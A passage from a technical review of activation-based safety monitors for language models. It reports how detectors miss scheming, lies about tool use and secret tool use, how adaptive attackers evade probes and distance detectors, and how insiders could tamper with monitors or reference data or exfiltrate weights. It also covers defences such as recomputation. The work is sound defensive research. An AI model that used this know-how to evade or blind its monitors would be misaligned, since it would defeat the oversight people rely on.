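| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
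| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight test sets | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both detectors raised average recall over the seven held-out failures by about eight points, with the largest gain on jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues report averages over all eight test sets, which are higher because they include familiar kinds of harm. Both averages obscure how much the results differed between failures. Average recall rose from 54% to 68% on the four failures that the guard model could partly detect, but the other three went almost entirely undetected whatever the researchers added.

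The Mahalanobis distance also helped less at stricter thresholds. When the monitors could flag 2% of familiar safe conversations, it raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3%. When they could flag only 0.5%, average recall rose from 33.7% to 34.9%. Deployed systems need far lower rates, at which the distance might not help at all.

Feng and colleagues point out that a small guard model with detectors can match a much larger one without them. With both detectors, a Qwen 2.5 guard model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for one with 32 billion parameters and no detectors. The same two detectors barely improved the largest Gemma model's recall, from 40.4% to 40.8%, possibly because the researchers used the same training settings for every size.

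The researchers also tested the obvious alternative, training on more kinds of failure. For each of the seven failures, they trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on the original data plus the other six. Recall on scheming rose from 37% to 82%, but recall on insecure code reached only 2%. Average recall across the seven was 52%, compared with 39% for the original guard model with both detectors. Part of that gain came from similarities between the test sets, two of which involve misusing tools, and the researchers conclude that diverse training data helps with only some new failures. Still, developers who can get more examples of harm may gain more from training on them than from measuring distance.

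### Why the tool and code failures stay hidden

To understand why the gains were uneven, Feng and colleagues plotted the guard model's activations along the directions in which they varied most. They used Qwen 2.5 32B, which had the same three blind spots as Gemma. The familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling behaviour also lay along this line, so a detector that measures distance from the familiar data added little. The tool failures and insecure code lay well away from the line, and for these the distance produced the largest gains over the guard model alone.

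Those gains were tiny in absolute terms. Recall rose from zero to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% on lies about tools. The direction of the activations explains where the distance improved recall most, but not why the monitor still missed nearly all of the tool and code failures.

The guard model's confidence is probably part of the reason. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and were labeled "safe", so the guard model learned to treat them as safe. Because the combined score is a weighted sum, a guard model that is confident but wrong can suppress alarms from the detector meant to catch its mistakes. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold for the combined score is 6. A conversation with a guard score of −2 then needs a distance above 80 to raise an alarm. With a more confident score of −5, it needs a distance above 110, which is beyond the typical range.

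Perplexity has a different weakness because it is an average, which a short lie may barely change. Flattery raises the average by filling a whole answer with unlikely words. A lie about a tool may consist of a single unexpected function name or a false "created successfully" at the end of a long, otherwise ordinary conversation.

### Harmless Swahili

To measure the other kind of error, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili by machine. Their content was as harmless as before, but nothing in the restricted training set resembled them. The researchers kept the same thresholds:

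| Monitor | Average recall on all eight unsafe test sets | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With a second model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With distance and perplexity | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The monitor that used the Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili but less than 2% of the insecure code. Using perplexity instead gave most of the same gain in recall with about a ninth as many false alarms. For the row on stated uncertainty, the researchers asked another language model how sure it was that the conversation was acceptable. This method increased recall less, but Swahili hardly affected it.

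Feng and colleagues reply that developers can add harmless but unfamiliar inputs to the reference data. Adding only 20 safe Swahili conversations cut the false-alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on the unsafe test sets stayed the same.

So few examples can make such a difference because they change the covariance. Suppose 10,000 reference activations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili text lies 100 units away along it. Its squared distance in that direction is 10,000. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference set hardly moves the average, but it raises the variance to about 21, which reduces the squared distance to about 480.

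By the same arithmetic, a harmful activation 40 units out in that direction would have had a squared distance of 1,600 before the update and about 76 after it. Teaching the detector to accept harmless Swahili can therefore make it less sensitive to harmful Swahili. The benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so the unchanged average recall doesn't rule this out.

Swahili is also an easy case because a reviewer can see at a glance what the flagged conversations have in common. Real traffic contains many languages, file formats, specialist subjects and odd writing habits, often in combination. Each new kind may set off a burst of false alarms until someone notices it, checks that it is harmless and adds examples to the reference data. Even then, a false-alarm rate of 7.6% is over seven times the intended 1%. The reviewer also has to be right, since harmful examples in the reference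 data would teach the detector to ignore them.

The reply is therefore convincing for large, uniform groups of harmless users, such as those writing in a new language, because a developer can handle each group once. It is much less convincing for rare requests, because a request that is unusual in its own way may never come up again.

Another remedy is to also give the detector examples of harm. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, found that detectors trained on a single class of data tend to confuse unfamiliar harmless inputs with malicious ones. Their method learns a projection of the activations that separates known harmless inputs from known malicious ones, then computes a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score that contrasts the two classes. They report the best results so far on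 attack types missing from the training data. However, like Chen and colleagues' corrected cluster detector, their method loses the advantage of learning from normal data alone.

### Blocking or escalating

In the earlier example of a service with 100 harmful requests in a million, a 1% false positive rate produced about 10,000 false alerts. At that rate, the best MOOD combination had an average recall of about 45% across familiar and held-out kinds of harm. It would produce only 45 true alerts, so one alert in 223 would be real. The guard model alone would produce 39 true alerts for the same number of false ones, so using the two detectors together would catch six more harmful requests per million.

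That calculation assumes all the harmless traffic looks familiar. If 1% of it, or 10,000 requests, were as unfamiliar to the distance detector as Swahili was, the monitor would flag nearly all of them, and the false alerts would almost double. Adding 20 examples to the reference data would reduce the false alerts from that group to about 760.

Harm may well be this rare in practice. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 of them, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system.

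At such rates, blocking every flagged request would turn away more than 200 harmless users for each harmful one it stopped. Sending flagged requests to a second check is much more practical. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible check, in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation right after responding to it. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, at a 1% false positive rate.

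If the two checks made independent mistakes, the second would reduce the 10,000 false alerts to about 100 and keep 35 of the 45 true ones. About one in four of the remaining alerts would be real, and human reviewers could manage that number. The first stage could then use a lower threshold. At a 2% false positive rate, the guard model with Mahalanobis distance had an average recall of 56.3%, so it would pass on 56 harmful requests and 20,000 harmless ones. The second check would reduce these to 44 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones.

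These figures are probably optimistic. A conversation strange enough to cause errors in one monitor may also cause them in the other, and the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. The second check receives only what the first one flags, so if the harmful requests were all for insecure code, almost none would reach it. Because self-assessment comes after the response, it is better suited to finding misuse than to stopping an individual answer.

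Escalation is already common. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues put in front of their classifier escalates about 110 conversations for every one the complete system refuses. OpenAI monitors its own agents in more stages, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally a human response.

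OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, similarly treats a flag as a reason to review an agent's actions, not as proof that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a rule. The monitoring system can still stop a conversation when it identifies a possible problem, so a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work.

### Using an alarm as a reason to retrain

An unusual activation can also show a developer where the existing safety classifier lacks training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a system around this idea in *AdaptiveGuard*. They worked with a toll-road company that runs a customer-service assistant, and were concerned that safety classifiers stay fixed while attackers find new methods. In their tests, LlamaGuard 8B, a widely used guard model, caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% to 50% after they applied three known jailbreak techniques.

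AdaptiveGuard is a 137-million-parameter classifier, based on GPT-2, that labels each prompt as safe or unsafe. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from the prompt's activation to the average activation of each class and takes the smaller of the two. If that distance exceeds a set threshold, the system treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and uses it to retrain the classifier. Each update adjusts only a small set of added weights, to limit how much the classifier forgets.

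Yang and colleagues tested the alarm on 1,050 jailbreak prompts, made with ten techniques, and 954 familiar prompts. It caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. The classifier then typically needed two updates to reach its best performance against a new technique, compared with four for LlamaGuard. On familiar prompts, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, stayed at about 85%. When the researchers tested a single classifier on all ten techniques in sequence, it eventually caught every held-out attack.

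The 96.8% depends on a test set in which over half the prompts were attacks. The figures imply that the detector also flagged about 33 of the 954 familiar prompts, or 3.5%, although the threshold was set to flag 1% of the training data. At that rate, a million requests that included 100 attacks would produce about 35,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 300 would be real. The detector's training data also included more than 17,000 jailbreak prompts, which helped it separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests. The test therefore doesn't show how well distance from normal data could work alone.

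More importantly, every unfamiliar prompt in the test was a jailbreak, so the system could treat anything unfamiliar as unsafe and never be wrong. One of the ten jailbreak techniques was to translate a harmful request into Zulu. A customer asking in Zulu how to pay a toll might also be flagged, and if the system retrained itself on that request as an attack, it would learn to block other Zulu speakers too. The test would not have revealed this mistake, because it measured success only by how many attacks the classifier labelled unsafe, and the familiar prompts it used to check for forgetting were in ordinary English.

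AdaptiveGuard adds unfamiliar prompts to the examples of harm, while the MOOD researchers' remedy adds them to the examples of normal use. The distance can't show which is right for a given prompt, so a person or a more capable model has to label it before either system learns from it. With thousands of alarms a day, a developer could label a sample and look for groups that recur. That would work well for a new language or a popular jailbreak, but could easily miss an attack that someone uses only once.

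## Do detectors hold against an attacker who knows about them?

An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the attack to evade it. Most of the tests described so far did not include such attackers. In published tests that did, attackers have evaded distance detectors, probes and sparse-autoencoder monitors.

A detector can fail completely against an attacker who knows about it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a probe on the middle layer of Vicuna 7B, an older open model, that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. The probe blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of 100 prompts from an attacker who knew about it. On Llama 2, a probe of the same design blocked 49% of such prompts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes a similar failure across a broad set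 of recent defences. Their developers had reported attack success near zero, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### What robustness requires

A detector is robust if no activation the attacker can reach both passes the detector and produces the harm the attacker wants. High average accuracy can't establish robustness, because the attacker will search for an activation that does both and needs only one. Robustness depends on the attacker's access. A user can reach only the activations that some prompt produces, while someone who can train the model or add vectors to its activations can reach many more.

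*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that this kind of robustness is hard to get for classifiers. Suppose a detector either correctly labels or rejects every picture altered by up to ε. We can use it to build a classifier that correctly labels every picture altered by up to ε/2, without rejecting any. When the detector rejects an altered picture, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for a picture the detector accepts, and copies that label. The search always succeeds because the original picture is within range and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is within ε of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the copied label is correct.

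The search would take far too long to be practical, but the proof can be used to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. A detector that is 90% robust to changes of 8 brightness levels out of 255 implies a classifier that is 90% robust to changes of 4, but the best known classifier was only about 79% robust to changes of that size. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later tests broke many of those detectors. The proof covers only small changes of a fixed maximum size, and a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models. It is still a reason to doubt that detecting attacks is much easier than resisting them.

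Attackers can evade a detector even when it reads thousands of numbers. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) points out that they have already evaded distance detectors on raw activations. They don't have to control every number, because the detector reduces them all to one score, and only that score has to look normal. Extra dimensions also add harmless variation that can hide a change. In the earlier Gaussian example, at a 5% false positive rate, the Mahalanobis distance in 4,096 dimensions caught only 6% of activations shifted by δ = 3. In 15 dimensions it would catch about 41% of them.

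A detector is harder to evade if it measures something the attack has to change. Suppose an attack works only when it pushes some internal quantity below 2, and that quantity stays above 3 in ordinary traffic. A detector that flags values below 2 would catch every successful attack, even if the attacker knew exactly how it worked. A detector that measures other quantities might miss a successful attack, because those quantities could stay normal.

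### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar built a detector on this principle. A jailbreak has to stop the model from refusing, and models refuse largely through one direction in their activations, so the detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), tracks that direction through the model. It works in four steps:

1. At layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama 3 8B, average the activations for 100 harmful prompts and for 100 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction at that layer.
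2. For a new prompt, compute the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at each of the last five tokens. Three layers and five tokens give a fingerprint of 15 numbers.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from this fingerprint to the average harmless fingerprint and to the average harmful one, and keep the smaller of the two.
4. Flag the prompt if that distance exceeds a threshold, set so that about 5% of the harmful and harmless calibration prompts exceed it.

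The detector treats plainly harmful requests as normal because the model should refuse them without help. It looks for prompts that fit neither the harmless nor the plainly harmful pattern, and it needs no examples of jailbreaks. In the attack that Derya and Sunar studied, the prompts fell between the two groups at layer 18 and moved towards the harmful group by layer 32, while ordinary harmless and harmful prompts stayed with their own groups.

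They tested RTV on 164 prompts from this attack, nearly all of which had evaded JBShield, an earlier detector that reads one layer for each of two concepts. RTV had an AUROC of 0.99. It caught all 164 prompts at a 5% false positive rate and 81% of them at 1%. The test included only 200 ordinary prompts, so a 1% rate means two false alarms, and the test can't measure much lower rates.

Derya and Sunar then gave the attacker full knowledge of RTV, including its calibration statistics and threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7% of 100 harmful requests, compared with up to 53% for the earlier attack on JBShield, and took 13 times as many search steps on average. With only 100 requests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. Most attempts ran close to the limit of 600 steps, so an attacker allowed more steps might do better, although the successful attempts took only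 181 steps on average.

These results are promising, but they come from one model and one family of attacks. Derya and Sunar chose the layers and designed the fingerprint after studying the attack they used in the main test. Against nine standard jailbreaks, RTV caught every prompt from five of them but only 72% and 58% from two that use fluent, natural language. The 7% is therefore not an upper limit on what an informed attacker could achieve. They tested only attackers who choose the text, and left attackers with access to the model's embeddings to future work.

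The fluent prompts also expose a gap in the principle. Harmless prompts don't make the model refuse either, so a jailbreak that the model treats as harmless at every layer would have the same fingerprint as a harmless prompt. Derya and Sunar found that the informed attacker succeeded mainly on requests whose activations were already close to those of harmless prompts.

Another limit is that the harmless prompts used to calibrate and test RTV came from the same set of general instructions. Nobody has tested whether RTV would flag unfamiliar harmless text, as the MOOD monitor flagged Swahili. RTV does need few calibration prompts. With 20 of each kind it caught all 164 attack prompts, and with ten of each it caught 79%.

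Reading several layers also helped in a test with a different kind of attacker. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* describes a detector that measures how far the change from each layer to the next departs from normal, then combines these measurements into one distance. When an attacker trained a backdoor with full knowledge of the detector, it let through 4% of triggered prompts for one type of backdoor, 16.5% for a second and 76.5% for a third. A version that read only one layer let through 35% to 98.5%. The full detector had stopped all three types when the attacker ignored it. Using every layer made evasion harder but did not prevent it. The detector also flagged 12% to 16% of clean prompts in the main backdoor tests.

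### What a credible test reports

A figure such as 7% is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) call an attack adaptive only if the attacker prepares it using output from the detector or a similar one. Rewording a request until the model stops refusing is not enough. They also distinguish attackers who know only how the detector works from those who can query the deployed detector. Derya and Sunar gave their attacker even more access, to every detail of the detector.

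The attacker's budget matters as much as their knowledge. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a good example of how to report that budget. In it, 127 paid red-teamers attacked several versions of GPT-5 Mini, one of them with an added output monitor, usually for a bounty of $510 per combination of system and task type. Without the monitor, they succeeded on 36% of tasks against the original model, with an average of 33 attempts per task, and on 12% against a version trained to resist, with an average of 52. The attempt counts show that the lower rate did not come from less effort.

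Researchers also need to set the false positive rate before the attack begins. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on Llama stopped every attack of one kind, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in the same format, so it was detecting the format, not the harm. The probe caught 65% of attempts by an attacker who targeted it directly, and 30% still succeeded. A probe on Mistral caught none of the adaptive attacks, which is a reason to test more than one model.

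An attack should count as successful only if the model did something harmful. In one of Derya and Sunar's tests on JBShield, nearly half of the prompts that evaded the detector got no harmful answer, so counting every evasion as a success would have roughly doubled the apparent success rate. Grading errors can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The language model that graded answers for Alotaibi and Ahmed declined to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Treating these as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most defences. A human who checked 618 of the hardest responses judged 494 harmful, while the automatic graders labelled 402 harmful.

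Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend two further controls. The first is to run the same attack with no defence, since a low success rate may only show that the attack was weak. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded 74% of the time without any defence, and five of the seven safeguards they tested made no clear difference. The second is to repeat the attack, because its outcome depends partly on chance. After two runs on Llama 2, they seemed to have an answer about which safeguards fail together, but a third run overturned it.

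### Combining detectors

If one detector can't meet the condition for robustness, several might do so together. An attack then has to find an activation that passes all of them. As with Anthropic's probe and classifier, the benefit depends on how far their mistakes differ. If two detectors miss shares m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

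*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often combined detectors miss the same dangerous actions, using systems that check an AI agent's actions before they run. Two language models each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing one of these models with a set of fixed text rules reduced the misses to 1.3%, even though the rules alone missed 13.4%. Improving a detector doesn't necessarily improve the combination, since extra rules cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that groups of three language models had missed.

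Yang's tests had no adaptive attacker. Low correlation between detectors on ordinary traffic gives little protection against such an attacker, who can aim for the cases that every detector misses, however rare they are. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) found that combining weak defences for image classifiers did not produce a strong one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this on Vicuna with seven safeguards, including two activation probes and a guard model with 8 billion parameters. They first attacked each safeguard separately and predicted that a combination would fail only on requests where all its members had failed. Then they attacked the combinations themselves. These are the attack success rates:

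| Combination | Predicted | Measured | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two activation probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Probe and a system prompt encouraging refusal | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The pairs did no better than their stronger member. Six safeguards together gave a modest improvement, less than half the improvement expected from the separate tests. Nearly all the protection in the full system came from the guard model, and a second kind of attack succeeded against that model 19% of the time, up from 3%.

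All seven safeguards together also refused 83% of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate tests. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, they refused all but two. These prompts are harder than ordinary traffic, but a service that refused so many of them would be close to unusable for anyone working on sensitive subjects.

### Escalating in stages

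Running detectors in stages avoids much of that overhead but misses more attacks. Suppose two independent detectors each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless requests. If either can raise the alarm, the system misses 1% of attacks and flags about 2% of harmless requests. If the second checks only what the first has flagged, and both must agree, the system flags 0.01% of harmless requests but misses 19% of attacks.

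The staged systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind share this weakness, as would a system with functional attribution as its second stage. Besides lowering the first stage's threshold, an operator could send a random sample of unflagged requests to the second stage. If the sample is 1% of traffic, an attacker who makes 52 attempts has about a 41% chance that the second stage examines at least one of them. Sampling gives little protection if the attacker develops the attack on a copy of the model and sends only the finished version.

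When the last stage is a human reviewer, the results also depend on how researchers count referrals. One of Yang's language models referred 47 of 560 dangerous actions to a reviewer. Counting referrals as catches instead of misses reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right count depends on whether a reviewer is available and decides correctly, and Yang had no data on that.

### Keeping details secret

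An attacker can't prepare against a detector without a good enough copy of it. Ordinary probes are hard to keep secret, because anyone who trains a probe on the same model with similar data will probably find nearly the same direction. Aremu and colleagues avoid this by using a secret key to choose the direction at random. They then fine-tune the model so that its activations line up with that direction when it gives a harmful answer and point away from it otherwise. The monitor only has to compute the cosine between the activations and the secret direction.

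In a test on Qwen 2.5 7B, the attacker knew everything except the key. At a 1% false positive rate, an average of 37% of harmful answers evaded the monitor, compared with 79% to 93% for two guard models and an ordinary probe. The evasion rate ranged from 24% to 59% depending on the keys, and preparing against four other keys at once gave the attacker no clear advantage. The fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a coding test by about two points.

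Private test data may offer similar protection. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that compares two models' internal processing on a set of questions to check whether one derives from the other. An attacker who knew the method could disguise a model on questions they chose, but the method still identified the model when the owner used private questions.

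Missing more than a third of harmful answers is still a high failure rate, and Aremu and colleagues did not test attackers who can query the monitor. In practice, if a service blocks every flagged answer, an attacker learns something about the monitor's decision from each block, so a secret detector is safer when it logs alarms silently. The key must also stay secret, since an attacker who has it can prepare an attack against the real monitor instead of a substitute.

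## Can a detector catch someone with access to the system?

A secret key protects a monitor only from people who don't have it. Some employees can look up the monitor's settings, and a few can change the model or the software that runs it. An outsider who steals an employee's login can do the same. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the ICML 2026 conference, lists an AI company executive among the people a model might secretly serve. The insider may therefore be someone who approves changes to the system.

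No published study appears to have tested an activation detector against an insider who can change the detector. The closest evidence comes from tests in which attackers train the model's weights and from methods that check for tampering by running the model a second time.

### Four levels of access

An insider with the lowest level of access knows how the detector works but can't change anything. They are in the same position as the informed attackers in the previous tests, though they may know the threshold more exactly. The detector may still catch their attack, and an alarm is as reliable as it would be for an outsider's attack, as long as the rest of the system is intact.

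Someone with more access can supply a steering vector or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original ones. A monitor that reads the activations after the change may detect it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that steering stops being invisible once a model can reliably detect it. But their models still followed the steering, so any protection has to come from code that responds to the detection. The insider must not be able to change that code. Approved adapters also shift the activations, so a monitor would need separate reference data for each one. It may be simpler to refuse any vector or adapter that isn't on an approved list.

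An insider who can change the weights may leave evidence too, because the altered model's activations can differ from reference data collected before the change. But the insider can train the model to keep its activations looking normal, as in the obfuscated backdoor described earlier. If the operator then collects new reference data from the altered model, the altered activations become the baseline. The operator therefore needs to keep a clean copy of the model, or at least the old reference data, somewhere the insider can't reach.

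The last level is access to the serving code, the thresholds or the reference data. An insider with this access could keep even clear evidence in the activations from reaching the monitor, or stop the monitor from raising an alarm about it. Changes to the reference data may be the hardest to notice, because the monitor keeps running and producing plausible scores. Functional attribution became less accurate on images when 5% of its trusted examples were contaminated, and an insider could replace many more.

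### Why the monitor has to be out of reach

A monitor inside an altered system can check only the activations that the system passes to it. If the serving code passes on activations that differ from the ones the model used, the monitor may correctly report that everything it received was normal. A better distance measure or probe can't solve this problem. Asking the model to report interference doesn't solve it either, because the question and the answer pass through the same code.

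Computer security normally assumes that an attacker can't tamper with the monitor. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents that plan industrial maintenance, states that a monitor must be outside the attacker's reach "or it protects nothing". Its design assumes that the attacker can't modify the monitor's code or calibration data, among other things, so the operator has to ensure this by other means.

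An attacker who can't defeat the monitor may still be able to misuse it. *ConfGuard* treats forced escalation as a separate attacker goal, because an agent that keeps referring decisions to a person stops doing useful work. An attacker could also trigger so many false alarms that the operator raises the threshold.

Some of the best evidence of an insider's changes may lie outside the activations. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) considers an attacker with full administrator access who alters a model's state in memory. It recommends watching for unexpected access to the running program and changes to model files or the configuration. Records of these events describe the tampering directly, whereas an activation detector has to infer it from its effect on thousands of values, but an administrator may be able to edit the records too.

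### Verification by recomputation

A more promising approach is to check the work on a separate machine. It has four steps:

1. The serving system records the text, the version of the model and a compact summary of the activations, called a commitment, in a log that nobody can edit.
2. A process that the insider can't predict or influence picks a random sample of requests.
3. A trusted copy of the model, on separate hardware, recomputes the activations from the recorded text.
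4. The operator investigates any difference too large to be numerical noise.

This method checks whether this model produces these activations for this text, so it doesn't need a description of normal activations. A harmless request in Swahili should therefore pass. The method should detect steering, even towards an activation that would be natural for a different prompt, because the altered activation only has to differ measurably from the one the recorded prompt produces.

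The comparison has to allow for numerical noise, which arises because computers round numbers and add them in an order that varies with the hardware and the server's load. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different outputs. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia's A100 and H100 GPUs produce slightly different token scores for the same model.

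*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) deals with noise by recording only the 128 largest entries of a final-layer activation, once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large entries less. The entries are encoded as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens instead of the 262,000 needed for complete activations. A service that generates a billion tokens a day would store about 8 gigabytes instead of 8 terabytes. Making the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token.

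The main comparison uses the exponent of each number, which gives its rough size. TOPLOC rejects a result if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree. Honest runs across different GPUs and attention software had at most 28 disagreements, while altered prompts had at least 67 and different models at least 125. Ong and colleagues therefore had no false alarms or misses in their tests, but they expect small changes to a prompt or light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

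Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses subtler changes, such as storing the weights less precisely. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, multiplies each activation a by a random matrix P that the server and the verifier share:

f = Pa,  difference = |f_server − f_verifier|

This reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving distances. With two tokens, it detected weights compressed to 4 bits each with an AUROC above 0.999, counting only false positive rates up to 1%. Compressing the stored results that attention uses is a smaller change, and how much data it takes to detect depends heavily on the hardware. These are the bytes per token needed for an AUROC of 0.999:

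| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same type of GPU | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 30B, same type of GPU | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 30B, different types of GPU | 7.25 | 32 |

For Qwen, Activation-DiFR needed about 26 times as much data when verification used a different type of GPU. An operator can avoid most of this increase by verifying on the same type of hardware. *TAO* (2025) instead sets a separate tolerance for each kind of operation, and when two parties disagree about a result, it traces the dispute to a single operation.

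These tests cover changes to the model, prompt or numerical precision, but not steering vectors. A vector strong enough to change an answer probably disturbs the activations more than 4-bit compression does, but someone would have to measure it.

### Checking the text as well

Matching activations show that the trusted model produces those activations when it reads the text, but they don't prove that it wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider could produce the text some other way and still supply matching activations. The provider would then have to run the correct model as well, which would remove the savings from secretly using a cheaper one, but an insider who wants to influence the answers may not care about savings.

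Their second method, Token-DiFR, closes most of this gap by checking the choice of each token. A common way for a model to choose a token is to add a random number to every token's score and take the highest total. If the log includes the seed that generated the random numbers, the verifier can repeat the choice. The score for each token is

gap = highest total − total for the token in the recorded answer

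If the verifier's highest total is 12.00, rounding could explain a recorded token with a total of 11.98, but almost certainly not one with a total of 7. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUROC above 0.999. The check would miss steering that never changed a token, but that steering would also leave the answer unchanged.

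Comparing final-layer activations can also miss tampering in earlier layers if its effect fades before the final layer. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the server commit to the residual stream after every layer. The verifier then picks some entries and recomputes them from the committed inputs and the published weights, without running the whole model. For Llama 2 13B, this added 0.97% to the server's computing time, and verification took 0.12% of the time needed to generate the answer. The method detected 96.0% of attacks, compared with 82.6% for TOPLOC. The attacks included noise injected into the model and altered prompts, and were harder than those in TOPLOC's own tests.

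Baser and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance of catching a change. If the verifier includes the altered layer with probability p and checks k random entries in it, and a share ρ of the entries there are wrong, then

chance of detection ≥ p × [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. Steering at one layer makes only that layer's arithmetic wrong, because the layers above compute correctly from the altered vector. Suppose p is 0.5 and k is 100. If someone steers every token, nearly all the entries are wrong and the bound is about 50%. If someone steers one token in 1,000, it falls to about 5%.

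### How many requests to check

Rerunning every request would take a lot of compute, but a random sample can be enough to detect repeated tampering. If an operator audits 1% of requests and an insider alters 300, the chance that the audit misses all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 50 altered requests the chance is about 61%, and with a single one it is 99%. These figures assume that the comparison catches every altered request in the sample. If it catches only 82.6% of them, as TOPLOC did in tests by Baser and colleagues, the chance of missing all 300 rises to about 8%.

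Auditing takes little computation because the verifier can read a finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it token by token. Auditing 1% of requests would therefore add roughly 0.2% to 0.3% to the computation. False alarms may be a bigger burden, since a service that audits 1% of a million daily requests would get about 100 false alarms a day at a 1% false positive rate. An operator could audit a larger share of the requests where one altered answer would do serious damage, such as those that let an agent move money.

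The sample should consist of real requests. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) examined five methods that send a model questions designed to reveal changes. A dishonest provider could learn to recognise those questions, and once it did, the methods needed as many queries as testing with ordinary requests.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, study an attacker close to the insider at the highest level of access, who fully controls the server and hides pieces of the model's weights in ordinary-looking answers. An isolated server reruns a random sample and checks the tokens. They estimate that this would slow the theft at least 200-fold, so that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Their method doesn't monitor activations, but it shows that an operator would have to trust that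 the verification server hasn't been compromised, that the logs can't be altered, and that the attacker can't predict or influence the sample.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) extends this work so that an operator can check the evidence after every response without the chance of a false alarm growing over time. Some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected over 250 responses. Stealing a whole model may take too long at that rate, but an attacker could still leak a short secret.

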